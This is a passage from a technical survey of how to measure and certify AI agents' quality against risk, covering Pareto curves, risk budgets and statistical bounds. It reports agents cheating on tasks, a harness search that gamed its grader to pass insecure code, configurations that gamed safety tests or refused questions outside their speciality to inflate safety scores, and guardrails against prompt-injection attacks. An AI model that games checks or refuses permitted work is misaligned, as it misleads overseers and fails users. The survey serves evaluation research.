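Here nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j, and pⱼ is a factor below 1, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.7 for running a red light. Running two red lights therefore multiplies the score by 0.7², or 0.49. Worse infractions lower the score more, and a second infraction lowers it further, so this score avoids two weaknesses of the safe-success rate. But an unfinished route can score higher than a finished one.

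Suppose a route is 10 km long, with traffic lights at 2, 4, 6 and 8 km, and the car runs every red light it reaches. Stopping early carries no penalty beyond the lost distance. The last column uses a different penalty, explained below.

| Where the car stops | Route completed | Red lights run | Score with multiplied penalties | Score with a divided penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the second light | 40% | 1 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
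| Before the third light | 60% | 2 | 29.4 | 32.3 |
| Before the fourth light | 80% | 3 | 27.4 | 35.0 |
| At the destination | 100% | 4 | 24.0 | 36.8 |

With multiplied penalties, the car gets its highest score if it parks before the third light. Stopping there reduces harm, because the car runs two fewer red lights. But the software drives no better than before, and the passenger is stranded 4 km from the destination. A developer could raise the score by adding a rule that ends every trip at 6 km.

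Driving on through one more red light raises the score only if the completed distance grows by a factor of more than 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Going from 40% to 60% of the route multiplies the distance by 1.5, so the score rises. Going from 60% to 80% multiplies it by only 1.33, so the score falls. Each further kilometre adds a smaller proportion to the distance already driven, so on a long enough route, a car that keeps making mistakes at a steady rate will score higher by stopping early.

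Dividing the score by a total that grows with each mistake removes this incentive when mistakes occur at a steady rate. In the last column of the table, the penalty factor is 1/(1 + cn) after the car runs n red lights, with c = 3/7 so that the first one still lowers the score by 30%. The score now rises all the way to the destination. However, the penalty for repeated offences is milder, and four red lights leave the car with 37% of its score instead of 24%.

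### What to publish beside the score

Evaluators who report a safe-success rate should also report the completion rate and the violation rate over the same runs. From these three figures, a reader can rebuild all four groups:

completed with a violation = q − S

not completed, with a violation = v − (q − S)

In ShellBench, 48.3 − 42.9 = 5.4% of runs were correct but unsafe, and 17.1 − 5.4 = 11.7% failed on both correctness and safety. More than two-thirds of the runs with safety failures therefore also failed on correctness. In the cockpit tests, the share was 93%.

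Evaluators should also break down violations by severity, separately for completed and failed runs. ShellBench's freight task has one criterion about wrong payments, which 340 runs failed, and another about revealing private accounts of damaged goods, which 118 runs failed. A company choosing an agent to handle its bills may care much more about one than the other. Evaluators should list omissions separately too.

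Violations in failed runs can be the most expensive. Configuration B still settled the invoice in 50 of the 60 runs where it made a wrong payment. In the other 10, the company may have lost the money and still owe the supplier.

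## Plotting quality against risk and searching for both

The safe-success rate ranks B first for the invoice agent, although A makes far fewer wrong payments. Developers can avoid this problem by plotting each configuration's completion rate against its violation rate. Better configurations lie towards the upper left.

### Drawing the curve and choosing by budget

Developers can find the trade-off curve by sorting the configurations from lowest to highest violation rate and keeping each one that completes more tasks than all those before it. For the invoice agent, the order is D, A, E, B, C. Completion rises at every step, from 40% to 88%, so all five are on the curve. If the developers also tested F, which completes 77% of tasks and has violations in 4% of runs, it would not be on the curve, because A and E both complete more tasks with fewer violations. The graph leaves out cost, so the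 company might still use F if it were much cheaper.

A risk budget is a vertical line on this graph. The company picks the highest point on the line or to its left:

| Risk budget | Choice | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---:|
| below 0.4% | none | – |
| 0.4% to just below 1% | D: stops whenever unsure | 40% |
| 1% to just below 3% | A: all checks on | 78% |
| 3% to just below 6% | E: approval only above a set amount | 79% |
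| 6% to just below 15% | B: approval step removed | 85% |
| 15% or more | C: approval step and invoice checker removed | 88% |

A budget of 2% therefore selects A, 3% selects E, and 6% selects B. This method can select E, which no weighted sum can select. The company can also set the budget before anyone sees the results, which makes it harder to adjust the limit to suit a favourite configuration.

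The curve also shows that loosening the violation budget from 2% to 3% would add only 1 point of completion while tripling the violation rate, from A's 1% to E's 3%. A finance director who sees this would probably keep the 2% budget. E's measured rate is exactly 3%, so its true rate could easily be higher, and certifying that E meets the 3% budget would take more runs than drawing the curve.

### Reducing the curve to one number

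Researchers who compare search methods often want a score for a whole curve. The usual choice is the *hypervolume*, which *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020) defines as the size of the region that a set of points dominates, up to a chosen reference point. With two measures, this region is an area. For the invoice agent, suppose the reference point is 0% completion and a violation rate of r. The hypervolume is then the area under V(b), the best completion rate within each budget b:

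hypervolume = ∫ V(b) db, from b = 0 to b = r

With r = 20%, the area is 0.6 × 40 + 2 × 78 + 3 × 79 + 9 × 85 + 5 × 88 = 1,622. Dividing by 20 gives 81.1%, the average of the best completion rates over all budgets from 0% to 20%, counting the rate as zero for budgets that no configuration meets.

This average gives every budget the same importance, but a company usually has only one. Suppose one search finds only A, and another finds only B and C:

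| Reference violation rate | Hypervolume of A | Hypervolume of B and C |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 78 | 0 |
| 20% | 1,482 | 1,205 |
| 100% | 7,722 | 8,245 |

With the reference at 100%, B and C score higher, although neither meets a 2% budget. In a similar example from *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020), moving the reference point from (6, 6) to (11, 11) changes two sets' scores from 11 and 19 to 96 and 94, reversing their order. The paper also notes that hypervolume favours points where the curve bends sharply, such as A.

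*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes a common rule that puts the reference slightly beyond the worst values on the curve. For the invoice agent, that would be a violation rate of about 16.5%. But if the developers added a much riskier configuration that completed 90% of tasks, the reference would move and change every other set's score. A team with a fixed risk budget can instead put the reference at the budget, so that configurations over the limit add nothing to the score. Any team should also publish the curve, because the hypervolume doesn't show which configurations produced it.

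### A measured curve for choosing tools

*Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured a trade-off curve for the step where an agent receives its tools. An agent with access to thousands of tools cannot consider them all, so a retriever picks a short list for each request. If the list includes a tool that deletes files, the agent can delete files even when the request doesn't call for it.

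The main test used 1,000 requests and 2,032 tools. Each tool had a risk level from 1 (reads information and changes nothing) to 5 (could cause large-scale harm), and tools at level 3 or above counted as risky. The researchers trained one small network to predict how relevant a tool is to a request and another to predict the tool's risk. They then ranked the tools by

score = relevance − λ × risk

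The penalty λ applies only after training, so developers can draw a whole curve by varying it without retraining the networks. In the table, risk is the share of risky tools among the top five. Relevance is a standard ranking score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the right tools are near the top.

| Method | Risky tools in the top five | Relevance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original retriever | 0.176 | 0.429 |
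| Trained networks, λ = 0 | 0.188 | 0.558 |
| Trained networks, λ = 0.1 | 0.138 | 0.551 |
| Trained networks, λ = 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.526 |
| λ = 0.1, with score sharing | 0.145 | 0.562 |
| λ = 0.1, with score sharing and a rule filter | 0.073 | 0.522 |

Training for relevance alone made the lists much more relevant and slightly riskier. Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.2 cut the share of risky tools by nearly half and relevance by about 6%. Most of the loss in relevance came between 0.1 and 0.2, where each unit of risk removed reduced relevance by more than four times as much as it did between 0 and 0.1. A developer who looked only at the results for 0 and 0.2 would miss that a penalty of 0.1 reduces risk with little loss of relevance.

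Score sharing moves each tool's score closer to those of related tools, such as ones that people often need together. Combining it with a penalty of 0.1 produced safer and more relevant lists than the trained networks did with no penalty. The rule filter, which normally allows at most one risky tool per list, extends the curve to lower risk.

But the risk measure counts risky tools even when the request needs them. Among requests that called for a risky tool, the share whose list contained a suitable one fell from 66.0% with no penalty to 50.6% with a penalty of 0.1, and to 39.7% with the filter. Among the other requests, risky tools fell from 2.6% of the list to 1.5%. Much of the apparent gain in safety therefore came from requests that needed a risky tool. The risk labels are also uncertain, since a human expert who checked 150 tools gave exactly the same level as the label in 60% of cases.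 Because no agent ran the tools, the curve measures exposure to risky tools, not the harm they would do.

### Published figures for the risk axis

The security company Gray Swan publishes risk figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, which reports results from 17 safety benchmarks. One benchmark measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged across 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

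Differences this large can help a company decide which models to test, but they can't provide the risk values for its own agent, because its harness and tasks differ from Gray Swan's. Measured risk also depends on the kind of violation counted. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of Gray Swan's runs but failed a safety criterion in 9.5% of its runs on ShellBench, which also counts omissions.

### AgentBreeder's search for safer agents

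A trade-off curve shows only the configurations that someone has tried. Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, used an automated search to look for better ones. Their configurations arrange several calls to a language model, for instance as a debate or as a panel of experts. The search works as follows:

1. Start with seven hand-designed configurations, and test each on a capability benchmark and a safety benchmark.
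2. Group configurations whose names and code are similar.
3. Within each group, find the trade-off curve.
4. Have a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, modify one configuration from these curves or combine two.
5. Test the new configurations, add them to the population and repeat from step 2.

Grouping preserves variety by letting a panel of experts stay in the search even if a debate scores better on both measures. A later change may make the panel the better design. Each search ran for 20 rounds, with ten new configurations per round.

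The safety benchmark consists of harmful requests disguised by various tricks. A language model judged the answers against a list of principles. Rosser and Foerster ran a separate search for each of three capability benchmarks: DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science). From each search, they excluded any configurations that had gamed the safety test and chose the one with the highest sum of capability and safety scores. The table compares their choices with the safest of the seven starting configurations, which scored 40.8% on safety and 85.2% on a separate test of helpfulness.

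| Benchmark | Capability, safest starting configuration | Capability, chosen configuration | Safety, chosen | Helpfulness, chosen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DROP | 71.4% | 62.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| MMLU | 79.2% | 84.0% | 84.4% | 76.0% |
| GPQA | 30.8% | 36.8% | 49.2% | 86.8% |

Relative to 40.8%, the safety scores rose by 111% and 107% in two of the searches but by only 21% in the GPQA search, for an average gain of 79.4%. On DROP, the chosen configuration scored 9 points below the safest starting configuration and 16 points below the most capable one, so Rosser and Foerster's claim that capability stayed the same or improved holds only for MMLU and GPQA.

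The GPQA search also produced a configuration that scored 95.2% on safety. Its helpfulness was only 49.6%, because it refused questions outside its speciality with replies such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." Its capability score was 31.2%, about the same as the starting configurations. GPQA's science questions were within its speciality, so the refusals did not affect this score. On a graph of capability against safety, this configuration is on the trade-off curve and adds to the hypervolume.

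The invoice agent's configuration D is easier to spot, because the same invoices determine both its completion rate and its violation rate. When quality and safety are measured on different tasks, a search can find a configuration that answers one kind of task and refuses the other. Rosser and Foerster detected this with a third measure. Developers could also set a minimum for helpfulness, although a minimum of 80% would exclude the configuration Rosser and Foerster chose for MMLU.

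Rosser and Foerster also ran the search for capability alone. The resulting configurations scored between 39.4% and 58.0% on safety, and they found that the search did not strongly raise or lower safety, so a search that ignores safety doesn't always reduce it. When they rewarded capability and unsafe answers together, the search found a configuration that answered 81.6% of the harmful requests unsafely. Its DROP score of 67.7% was in the normal range, so someone checking only capability would not have noticed the problem.

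### Which candidates should a search keep?

Harmony Harness, which Yu and colleagues published in October 2026, searches for coding agents whose programs are both functional and secure. In the main experiments, agents based on Gemini 3.6 Flash filled in missing code in real C and C++ projects. The code counted as functional if it passed the project's tests and as secure if it withstood a known attack. Joint success required both on the same task, much like a safe-success rate.

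The researchers compared several rules for deciding which edited harnesses the search should keep. The table shows averages over three runs on the 30 tasks that the search used.

| Rule | Functional | Secure | Joint success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No search | 66.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Function only | 73.3% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| Security only | 70.0% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| Hard constraint | 70.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
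| Weighted sum | 70.0% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| Tchebycheff rule | 76.7% | 93.3% | 76.7% |

Searching for security alone did not produce any more programs that both worked and were secure, because the extra secure programs did not work. Evolving separate harnesses for function and security, then combining them, reached only 53.3%.

The search with a hard constraint stopped improving security once it had met the required level. Such a constraint rejects any harness below that level but gives no credit for exceeding it, so if the requirement is 60%, a harness with 90% security has no advantage over one with 60%. This is a reasonable way to choose a final configuration if 60% is enough. During a search, however, it gives no reason to build a margin above the requirement, which matters because security often falls on new tasks. Developers could raise the required level as the search progresses, but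 the comparison doesn't test this.

A weighted sum keeps rewarding security, but it accepts a loss of security in return for a larger gain in function. The Tchebycheff rule uses the Chebyshev score (the spelling varies), which counts only the largest weighted shortfall. The rule measures shortfalls from the best values so far. Suppose those values are 80% for function and 95% for security, the weights are equal, and the current harness scores 70% on both. An edit raises function to 76% and lowers security to 66%. The average rises from 70% to 71%, so the weighted sum accepts the edit. But the larger shortfall, on security, grows from 25 to 29 points, so the Tchebycheff rule rejects it.

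A rule with equal weights would always favor improving the weaker measure. To explore other trade-offs too, Harmony Harness uses several sets of weights at once and keeps the best harness for each. A new harness can replace at most two of them, so a single successful harness cannot displace all the others.

The rule accounts for only part of Harmony Harness's success. All the two-measure searches in the table also edited tools, skills and control logic separately, and planned a different workflow for each task. Without these features, the Tchebycheff rule reached a joint success rate of 63.3%. With them, its lead over the weighted sum was 6.7 points, or two tasks out of 30. Its 20-point lead on security, or six tasks, is stronger evidence that the rule helps.

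### Gains that disappear on unfamiliar tasks

Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison of the finished harnesses on BaxBench, where agents write the server side of web applications. These tasks are unlike those used in the search. The table shows how each search changed security, in percentage points, compared with the original harness.

| Search | C and C++ projects, search tasks | C and C++ projects, unfamiliar tasks | Web applications, search tasks | Web applications, unfamiliar tasks |
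|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Function only | +3.3 | −3.4 | +3.6 | −7.1 |
| Function and security in one score | +20.0 | 0.0 | +10.7 | +3.6 |
| Harmony Harness | +36.6 | +20.0 | +21.4 | +10.7 |

The search that optimised only for function slightly improved security on its own tasks and reduced it on unfamiliar ones. This would fit an agent tuned narrowly without regard to safety, but the two drops amount to only one task and two tasks, in sets of 30 C and C++ tasks or 28 web tasks. They are too small to show that optimising for function generally makes code less secure.

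The search with one combined score gained 20 points on its own C and C++ tasks, but none of that gain carried over to unfamiliar tasks. Yu and colleagues traced this to its harnesses, some of which treated every fault as the same type as those in the search tasks. One, for example, treated every fault as an attempt to read past the end of a block of memory.

In another variant, the editing model could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search kept any harness that did not lower the functional pass rate. This variant scored 100% on function, security and joint success, yet its code was not secure. It would still appear in the best corner of the graph. Developers should therefore draw the final curve with tasks the search has never used.

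### When quality and safety improve together

In one secure-coding run with the Tchebycheff rule alone, the original harness scored 56.7% on both function and security. After one round, the trade-off curve had two harnesses. One scored 70.0% on both measures, and the other scored 56.7% on function and 76.7% on security. After the third round, one harness scored 70.0% on function and 76.7% on security. It matched or beat every other harness on both measures, so it was the only point left on the curve.

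The hypervolume rose from 0.321 to 0.528 in the first round but only to 0.537 by the third, even though the last step removed the need to choose between function and security on the search tasks. On new tasks of a similar kind, however, the same run still had two harnesses with different strengths.

Yu and colleagues conclude that keeping a range of trade-offs should help most where function and security conflict, and call finding such cases the most important next step. One of their tests suggests a mild conflict. When they moved a harness from BaxBench to short programming tasks in five languages, it scored 15.5 points higher on security and 2.0 points lower on functionality than a standard Claude Code harness. Joint success was still 14.3 points higher.

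The trade-off is clearer in travel planning. In *MOAE*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran an agent seven times on each request, changing its instructions between runs to correct specific failures. They kept all seven results and applied a preference only at the end. Task scores measure how well a plan meets the request, and risk scores measure how much untrusted text from tools influenced the agent. Both run from 0 to 1.

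| Choice from the seven runs | Qwen3 task score | Qwen3 risk | Gemma 4 task score | Gemma 4 risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original agent, one run | 0.493 | 0.533 | 0.748 | 0.304 |
| Best task score | 0.668 | 0.499 | 0.871 | 0.247 |
| Balanced | 0.585 | 0.400 | 0.844 | 0.208 |
| Lowest risk | 0.497 | 0.129 | 0.650 | 0.063 |

Even the configuration with the best task score was less risky than the original agent, so safety improved somewhat without any loss of quality. Reducing risk further lowered the task score. With the lowest-risk configuration, it was 0.171 points below the best score for Qwen3 and 0.221 below for Gemma. A developer whose preference between quality and risk changes can choose again from the same seven runs, whereas a weighted search would usually have to start over.

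This approach suits travel plans, which have no effect until someone books them. An invoice agent cannot pay a supplier seven times and keep the best result, so it would need a sandbox for all but the final run. With Qwen3, the search also used about 451,000 tokens per request, compared with 59,000 for a single run.

### How a second objective can raise quality

Qian, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ParetoSaddler*, searched for agent harnesses with high quality and low running costs. On two sets of long office-style and everyday tasks, the results were better on both measures than those of a search for quality alone:

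| Harness | ClawMark quality | ClawMark cost per task | GAIA2 quality | GAIA2 cost per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 70.9% | $1.17 | 56.2% | $0.78 |
| Search for quality alone | 73.9% | $1.24 | 57.3% | $0.61 |
| ParetoSaddler, highest-quality choice | 81.4% | $1.01 | 62.9% | $0.45 |

The search for quality alone could have found the same harnesses, but a search that keeps only immediate gains in quality can get stuck. ParetoSaddler tests each new harness against its parent on three tasks, several times each. It reweights the results at random thousands of times to check how much they depend on a few lucky runs. It keeps the new harness if at least 70% of the reweighted results show either higher quality, or lower cost with a quality loss of at most 10 points.

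In one case, the parent harness had a perfect score on its three tasks. The new harness cost 17% less but scored 1.3 points lower on quality, so a search for quality alone would have rejected it. On a broader set of tasks, it scored slightly higher than its parent (72.9% versus 72.3%) and cost less ($0.88 versus $1.13). Later versions, including the final one, inherited its tendency to limit unnecessary exploration.

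Qian and colleagues also tested a stricter rule in a search for the lowest cost at an acceptable quality. Under this rule, the search kept only 3 candidates, compared with 11 under the looser rule, and ended with a worse harness. The looser search developed better harnesses from one that raised quality by 4 points and cost by 10.5%, which the stricter rule would have rejected. A search may therefore work better if it keeps candidates that nobody would deploy yet and applies the limit when choosing the final configuration.

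The cost objective may not explain the whole gain. When Qian and colleagues compared simple averages instead of reweighting the results, ParetoSaddler's highest-quality choice on ClawMark scored only 76.5%, so careful screening of noisy results also made a large difference.

A search for quality and safety could use the same approach, as long as the riskier intermediate versions ran only in a sandbox. But low cost can't replace low risk as the second objective, because a search for cheaper harnesses could remove an approval step or a second model's review to save time and tokens. Qian and colleagues did not measure safety, and they warn against treating their gains in quality and cost as evidence of it.

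## How many trials a risk limit needs

Every point on a trade-off curve is an estimate from a limited number of runs. A risk budget applies to the true violation rate, which is the rate an agent would show over an unlimited number of runs. The measured rate can be well below the true rate by chance. This error matters more for risk than for quality because violations are much rarer than completed tasks.

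### Why rare events take more runs

If an event has probability p and n runs are independent, the standard error of its measured rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

It takes about 28 runs to estimate configuration A's 78% completion rate with a standard error of one tenth of the rate, but 9,900 runs to estimate its 1% violation rate with the same relative precision.

A rare disaster may not show up at all. If its probability is 1 in 1,000 per run, the chance of completing 100 runs without one is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The last column of the table, taken from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), gives the number of runs at which the chance of seeing no event falls below 5%.

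| True rate | No event in 100 runs | No event in 1,000 runs | No event in 10,000 runs | Runs needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 36.6% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% | under 0.01% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 29,956 |

The same calculation gives an upper bound on the risk after n runs without a violation. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

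(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If n runs produce no failures, the 95% upper limit p on the failure rate satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. After 100 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be about 3%, and meeting a risk limit of 2% requires about 150 such runs.

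*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed that their operations had no deaths or complications. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) shows that 100 trials can be too few to detect a low abort rate. It tested robot skills, such as stacking bowls or putting a phone on a stand, and required at least 95 successes and no safety aborts in 100 trials. A skill with a true abort rate of 1% passes such a test 37% of the time. Two versions of the phone skill differed by only one abort, but one passed and the other failed. The researchers then ran four borderline skills on 300 new layouts. All four succeeded in 96% to 97% of trials,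 but their abort rates ranged from almost zero to between 3% and 4%.

### Testing configuration A against a 2% budget

When some runs do contain violations, the bound follows the same logic. It is the rate at which seeing so few violations would have only a 5% chance. For 2 violations in 200 runs, the chances of seeing none, one or two must add up to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ + 200p(1 − p)¹⁹⁹ + 19,900p²(1 − p)¹⁹⁸ = 0.05

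The solution is p = 3.1%, so 2 violations in 200 runs do not show that an agent meets a 2% budget. For A's 10 violations in 1,000 runs, the sum has eleven terms and the solution is 1.7%, so A passes at 95% confidence, although the measured rate is 1% in both cases. Statisticians call the solution the Clopper–Pearson bound.

A short test also rejects most good configurations. An agent can pass a 1,000-run test with up to 12 violations, but it can't have any in a 200-run test. If its true violation rate is 1%, it would pass the 1,000-run test about 79% of the time and the 200-run test only 13% of the time. Configuration E had 30 violations in 1,000 runs, which puts the upper bound on its violation rate at 4.0%, so it fails a budget of 3%.

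Comparing two configurations takes more runs than checking one against a limit. Kaur calculates that evaluators need about 3,679 prompts per configuration for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

More revealing tests can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a team of attackers succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe agent and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed attack campaign then makes the odds that the agent is safe nine times higher. If the evaluators instead sent a fixed set of prompts, which caused harm 0.1% of the time with an unsafe agent and 0.05% with a safe one, they would need about 4,400 harmless answers for the same shift. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and real evaluators would have to measure them, for instance by attacking a model they know to be unsafe. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains,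 because the attackers base each prompt on the previous answers.

### How selection makes risk look lower

An automated search can favour riskier configurations, but it also favours those whose measured risk was low by luck. Suppose an optimiser tries 20 versions of the invoice agent, each with a true violation rate of 4%, and tests each on its own 200 invoices. Each version has 8 violations on average, but the lowest count among the 20 averages 3.3, a rate of 1.7%. In 86% of such searches, at least one version has 4 violations or fewer and appears to meet a 2% budget. The effect is smaller if every version handles the same invoices, because the versions' results then tend to rise and fall together.

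Even with a 95% bound calculated for each candidate, testing many candidates can let one that exceeds the risk limit pass. Suppose all 20 versions have true violation rates just above the 2% limit, and each gets 1,000 runs. Each has a 3.8% chance of passing with 12 violations or fewer, so the chance that at least one passes is about 54%.

One remedy is to choose a winner first and then test only that configuration on fresh invoices. A configuration with a 4% violation rate would average 40 violations in 1,000 new runs and almost certainly fail. But if the winner fails and the team uses that result to pick another, the test data are no longer fresh.

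The other remedy is to correct for the number of candidates. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted 5% chance of error among them, so each of 20 candidates must pass a test with a 0.25% chance of error. That allows at most 8 violations in 1,000 runs instead of 12. A would fail this stricter test, so trying many candidates makes it harder to certify a good one.

### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turned this correction into a general method for choosing a system's settings. The user picks a risk limit α and an acceptable chance of error δ, and the method proceeds as follows:

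1. For each configuration, assume that its true risk is above α.
2. Calculate a *p-value*, which for violations is the chance of seeing so few if the true rate were exactly α.
3. Certify the configurations whose p-values are low enough after a correction for testing several at once.
4. Choose any certified configuration, for instance the one with the highest quality.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified configuration is within the risk limit. The user can therefore compare the quality of the certified configurations on the same test data without weakening the guarantee. The method may not certify any configuration.

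For the invoice agent, with a limit of 2% and δ = 5%, the p-values are:

| Configuration | Runs with a violation, of 1,000 | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|
| D: stops whenever unsure | 4 | 0.00001 |
| A: all checks on | 10 | 0.0102 |
| E: approval only above a set amount | 30 | 0.99 |
| B: approval step removed | 60 | 1.00 |
| C: approval step and invoice checker removed | 150 | 1.00 |

With five configurations, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.01. D passes but A narrowly misses, so the company would have to deploy D, which completes only 40% of its tasks.

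The company can certify A with the same data by using *fixed-sequence testing*. Before the test, it lists the configurations from most to least cautious. It then tests them in that order, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. D and A pass and E fails, so the company can deploy A. The company doesn't need to divide the 5% among the configurations, because a false certification can happen only if the first configuration that is truly over the limit passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The company must choose the order without looking at the test data, and a poor order can end the sequence before it reaches a good configuration.

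Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method mainly to image recognition. In one experiment, a classifier labeled only the photographs for which its confidence passed a threshold, and the method chose the threshold so that at most 15% of those labels were wrong. The method also works for losses between 0 and 1, such as severity weights, with a different formula for the p-value. It doesn't require stricter settings to always reduce risk, which is useful because sometimes they don't.

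Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the same approach in Redline, a procedure for choosing faster settings for a language model. They define risk as the chance that the model answers a question correctly with the original setting but not with the faster one. Average accuracy can hide these losses because the model also gets some new questions right with the faster setting. They compared Redline with a rule that allowed a small drop in average accuracy. Whenever the allowed drop was large enough for the rule to match Redline's speed on another model, the rule exceeded a 10% risk budget on one set of maths problems in most random splits of the data. Redline kept to its permitted failure rate, but its precision is limited. With eight candidate settings and a 5% budget, a setting whose true risk is 3% needs about 1,000 test questions to have an 80% chance of passing.

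### Pareto Testing

A search may produce thousands of configurations with no obvious order from safest to riskiest. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, use part of the data to find a good order:

1. Split the test data in two.
2. On the first part, measure every configuration and keep only those on the trade-off curve.
3. Order these by how clearly they seem to meet the risk limit.
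4. On the second part, test them in that order and stop at the first failure.
5. Among those that pass, choose the best on the remaining measures.

The selection effect does no harm in the first part, because only the second part is used to determine which configurations pass. In the experiments, the configurations were 6,480 ways of skipping some of a language model's computation, and the risk was lost accuracy. Choosing the configuration that used the least computation among those that appeared to meet the limit led to violations more often than the allowed 10% of the time. On all five text-classification tasks, Pareto Testing stayed within that 10% and found configurations that used less computation than those found by the other methods with a guarantee.

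With so many candidates, Bonferroni would be very strict. At δ = 10% and a risk limit of 2%, a configuration with no violations needs 114 runs to pass if it is the only one tested, but 549 if it is one of 6,480. Pareto Testing avoids this correction but leaves fewer runs for the final test. If the invoice company used half of A's runs to find the order and saw 5 violations in the other 500, the 95% upper bound would be 2.1%, and A would fail. Splitting the data therefore makes more sense for a large search than for five configurations that the company can order in advance.

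### Certifying a guardrail's instructions

These methods fix the list of candidates before the final test. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, also let the results guide the search for new ones. Their guardrail is a language model that reads a text and replies with a decision to block or allow it. They change only its system prompt, the standing instructions that tell it how to decide, and aim to

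maximise the share of harmless texts allowed, subject to the share of attacks missed ≤ α

Two procedures look for such a prompt. CPS ("certified prompt search") generates 20 prompts from training data, tests each on separate data with a Bonferroni correction, and picks the certified prompt that allows the most harmless texts. CRISP runs for up to 20 rounds. In each round, it rewrites the best certified prompt to allow more harmless texts and rewrites the least risky uncertified prompt to catch more attacks.

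CRISP reuses the same protected data, which would normally invalidate the guarantee, so it limits what information from them reaches the search. If a prompt's risk looks too high on the training data, CRISP rejects it without using the protected data. Otherwise, it compares the results from both datasets. If the training data give the more cautious bound, CRISP returns only that bound to the search. If not, it returns a rounded figure from the protected data, which uses up part of a fixed allowance. The search ends when the allowance runs out.

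For both procedures, the chance that the chosen prompt misses more than a share α of attacks is at most δ, which Jawad and colleagues set at 10%. A second guarantee, which has its own chance of failing, limits how far the share of harmless texts the prompt allows can fall below that of the best certified prompt. With CPS and about 900 harmless test texts, that gap can be 12 percentage points.

The table shows results with GPT-5.4-mini as the guardrail on BIPIA, a collection of texts that may contain hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system. GEPA, ProTeGi and MIPROv2 are prompt optimisers that maximise average accuracy.

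| Method | Limit on missed attacks | Attacks missed | Harmless texts allowed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting prompt | none | 38% | 93% |
| GEPA | none | 40% | 95% |
| MIPROv2 | none | 21% | 88% |
| ProTeGi | none | 15% | 78% |
| CRISP | 10% | 1% | 78% |
| CRISP | 20% | 14% | 85% |
| CRISP | 30% | 18% | 89% |
| CPS | 30% | 17% | 86% |

GEPA searched for higher average accuracy and left the share of missed attacks about as high as before. CRISP's prompts followed the limit, and relaxing it let more harmless texts through. At a limit of 30%, CRISP did only slightly better than MIPROv2, so CRISP's main advantage there is the guarantee.

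Across two guardrail models, two datasets and three limits, CRISP found a certified prompt in all 12 cases and CPS in 8. Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on separate test data. CPS probably failed in some cases because there was too little data. The smaller dataset had only 149 attacks for certification, so under CPS's correction a prompt could miss at most 5 of them (3.4%) and still be certified for a limit of 10%.

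Jawad and colleagues then repeated the CRISP search on 50 random splits of BIPIA. With a limit of 20%, it certified a prompt in 49 splits, and all 49 prompts met the limit on the test data. With a limit of 30%, it certified a prompt in all 50, and all 50 met the limit. The guarantee required only 90% to do so. On average, the prompts missed 9% and 15% of attacks respectively, about half of each limit. The method is therefore cautious, and a less cautious one might have let through more harmless texts. The splits all came from the same collection, so the results do not show how the prompts would handle new kinds of attack.

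### A cheaper system that failed its final test

*RAGWarrant* (Krueger, Krause and Pocquette, 2026) applies a similar rule to systems that look up documents before answering a question. Its software approves a cheaper or faster version only if quality has probably not fallen by more than a margin set in advance, often 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. With that margin, the whole confidence interval for the change in quality has to be above −0.01, and savings can't make up for failing this test.

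In one experiment, a method for choosing cheaper ways to look up documents passed validation on all four parts of the data. On four new sets of questions, it again reduced cost and the number of searches, but RAGWarrant blocked it because three of the sets showed a risk of lower answer quality. The selection effect could explain this result, though the new questions may also have differed from the old ones. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, another version made fewer searches but lowered quality by 0.041, so RAGWarrant blocked it too.

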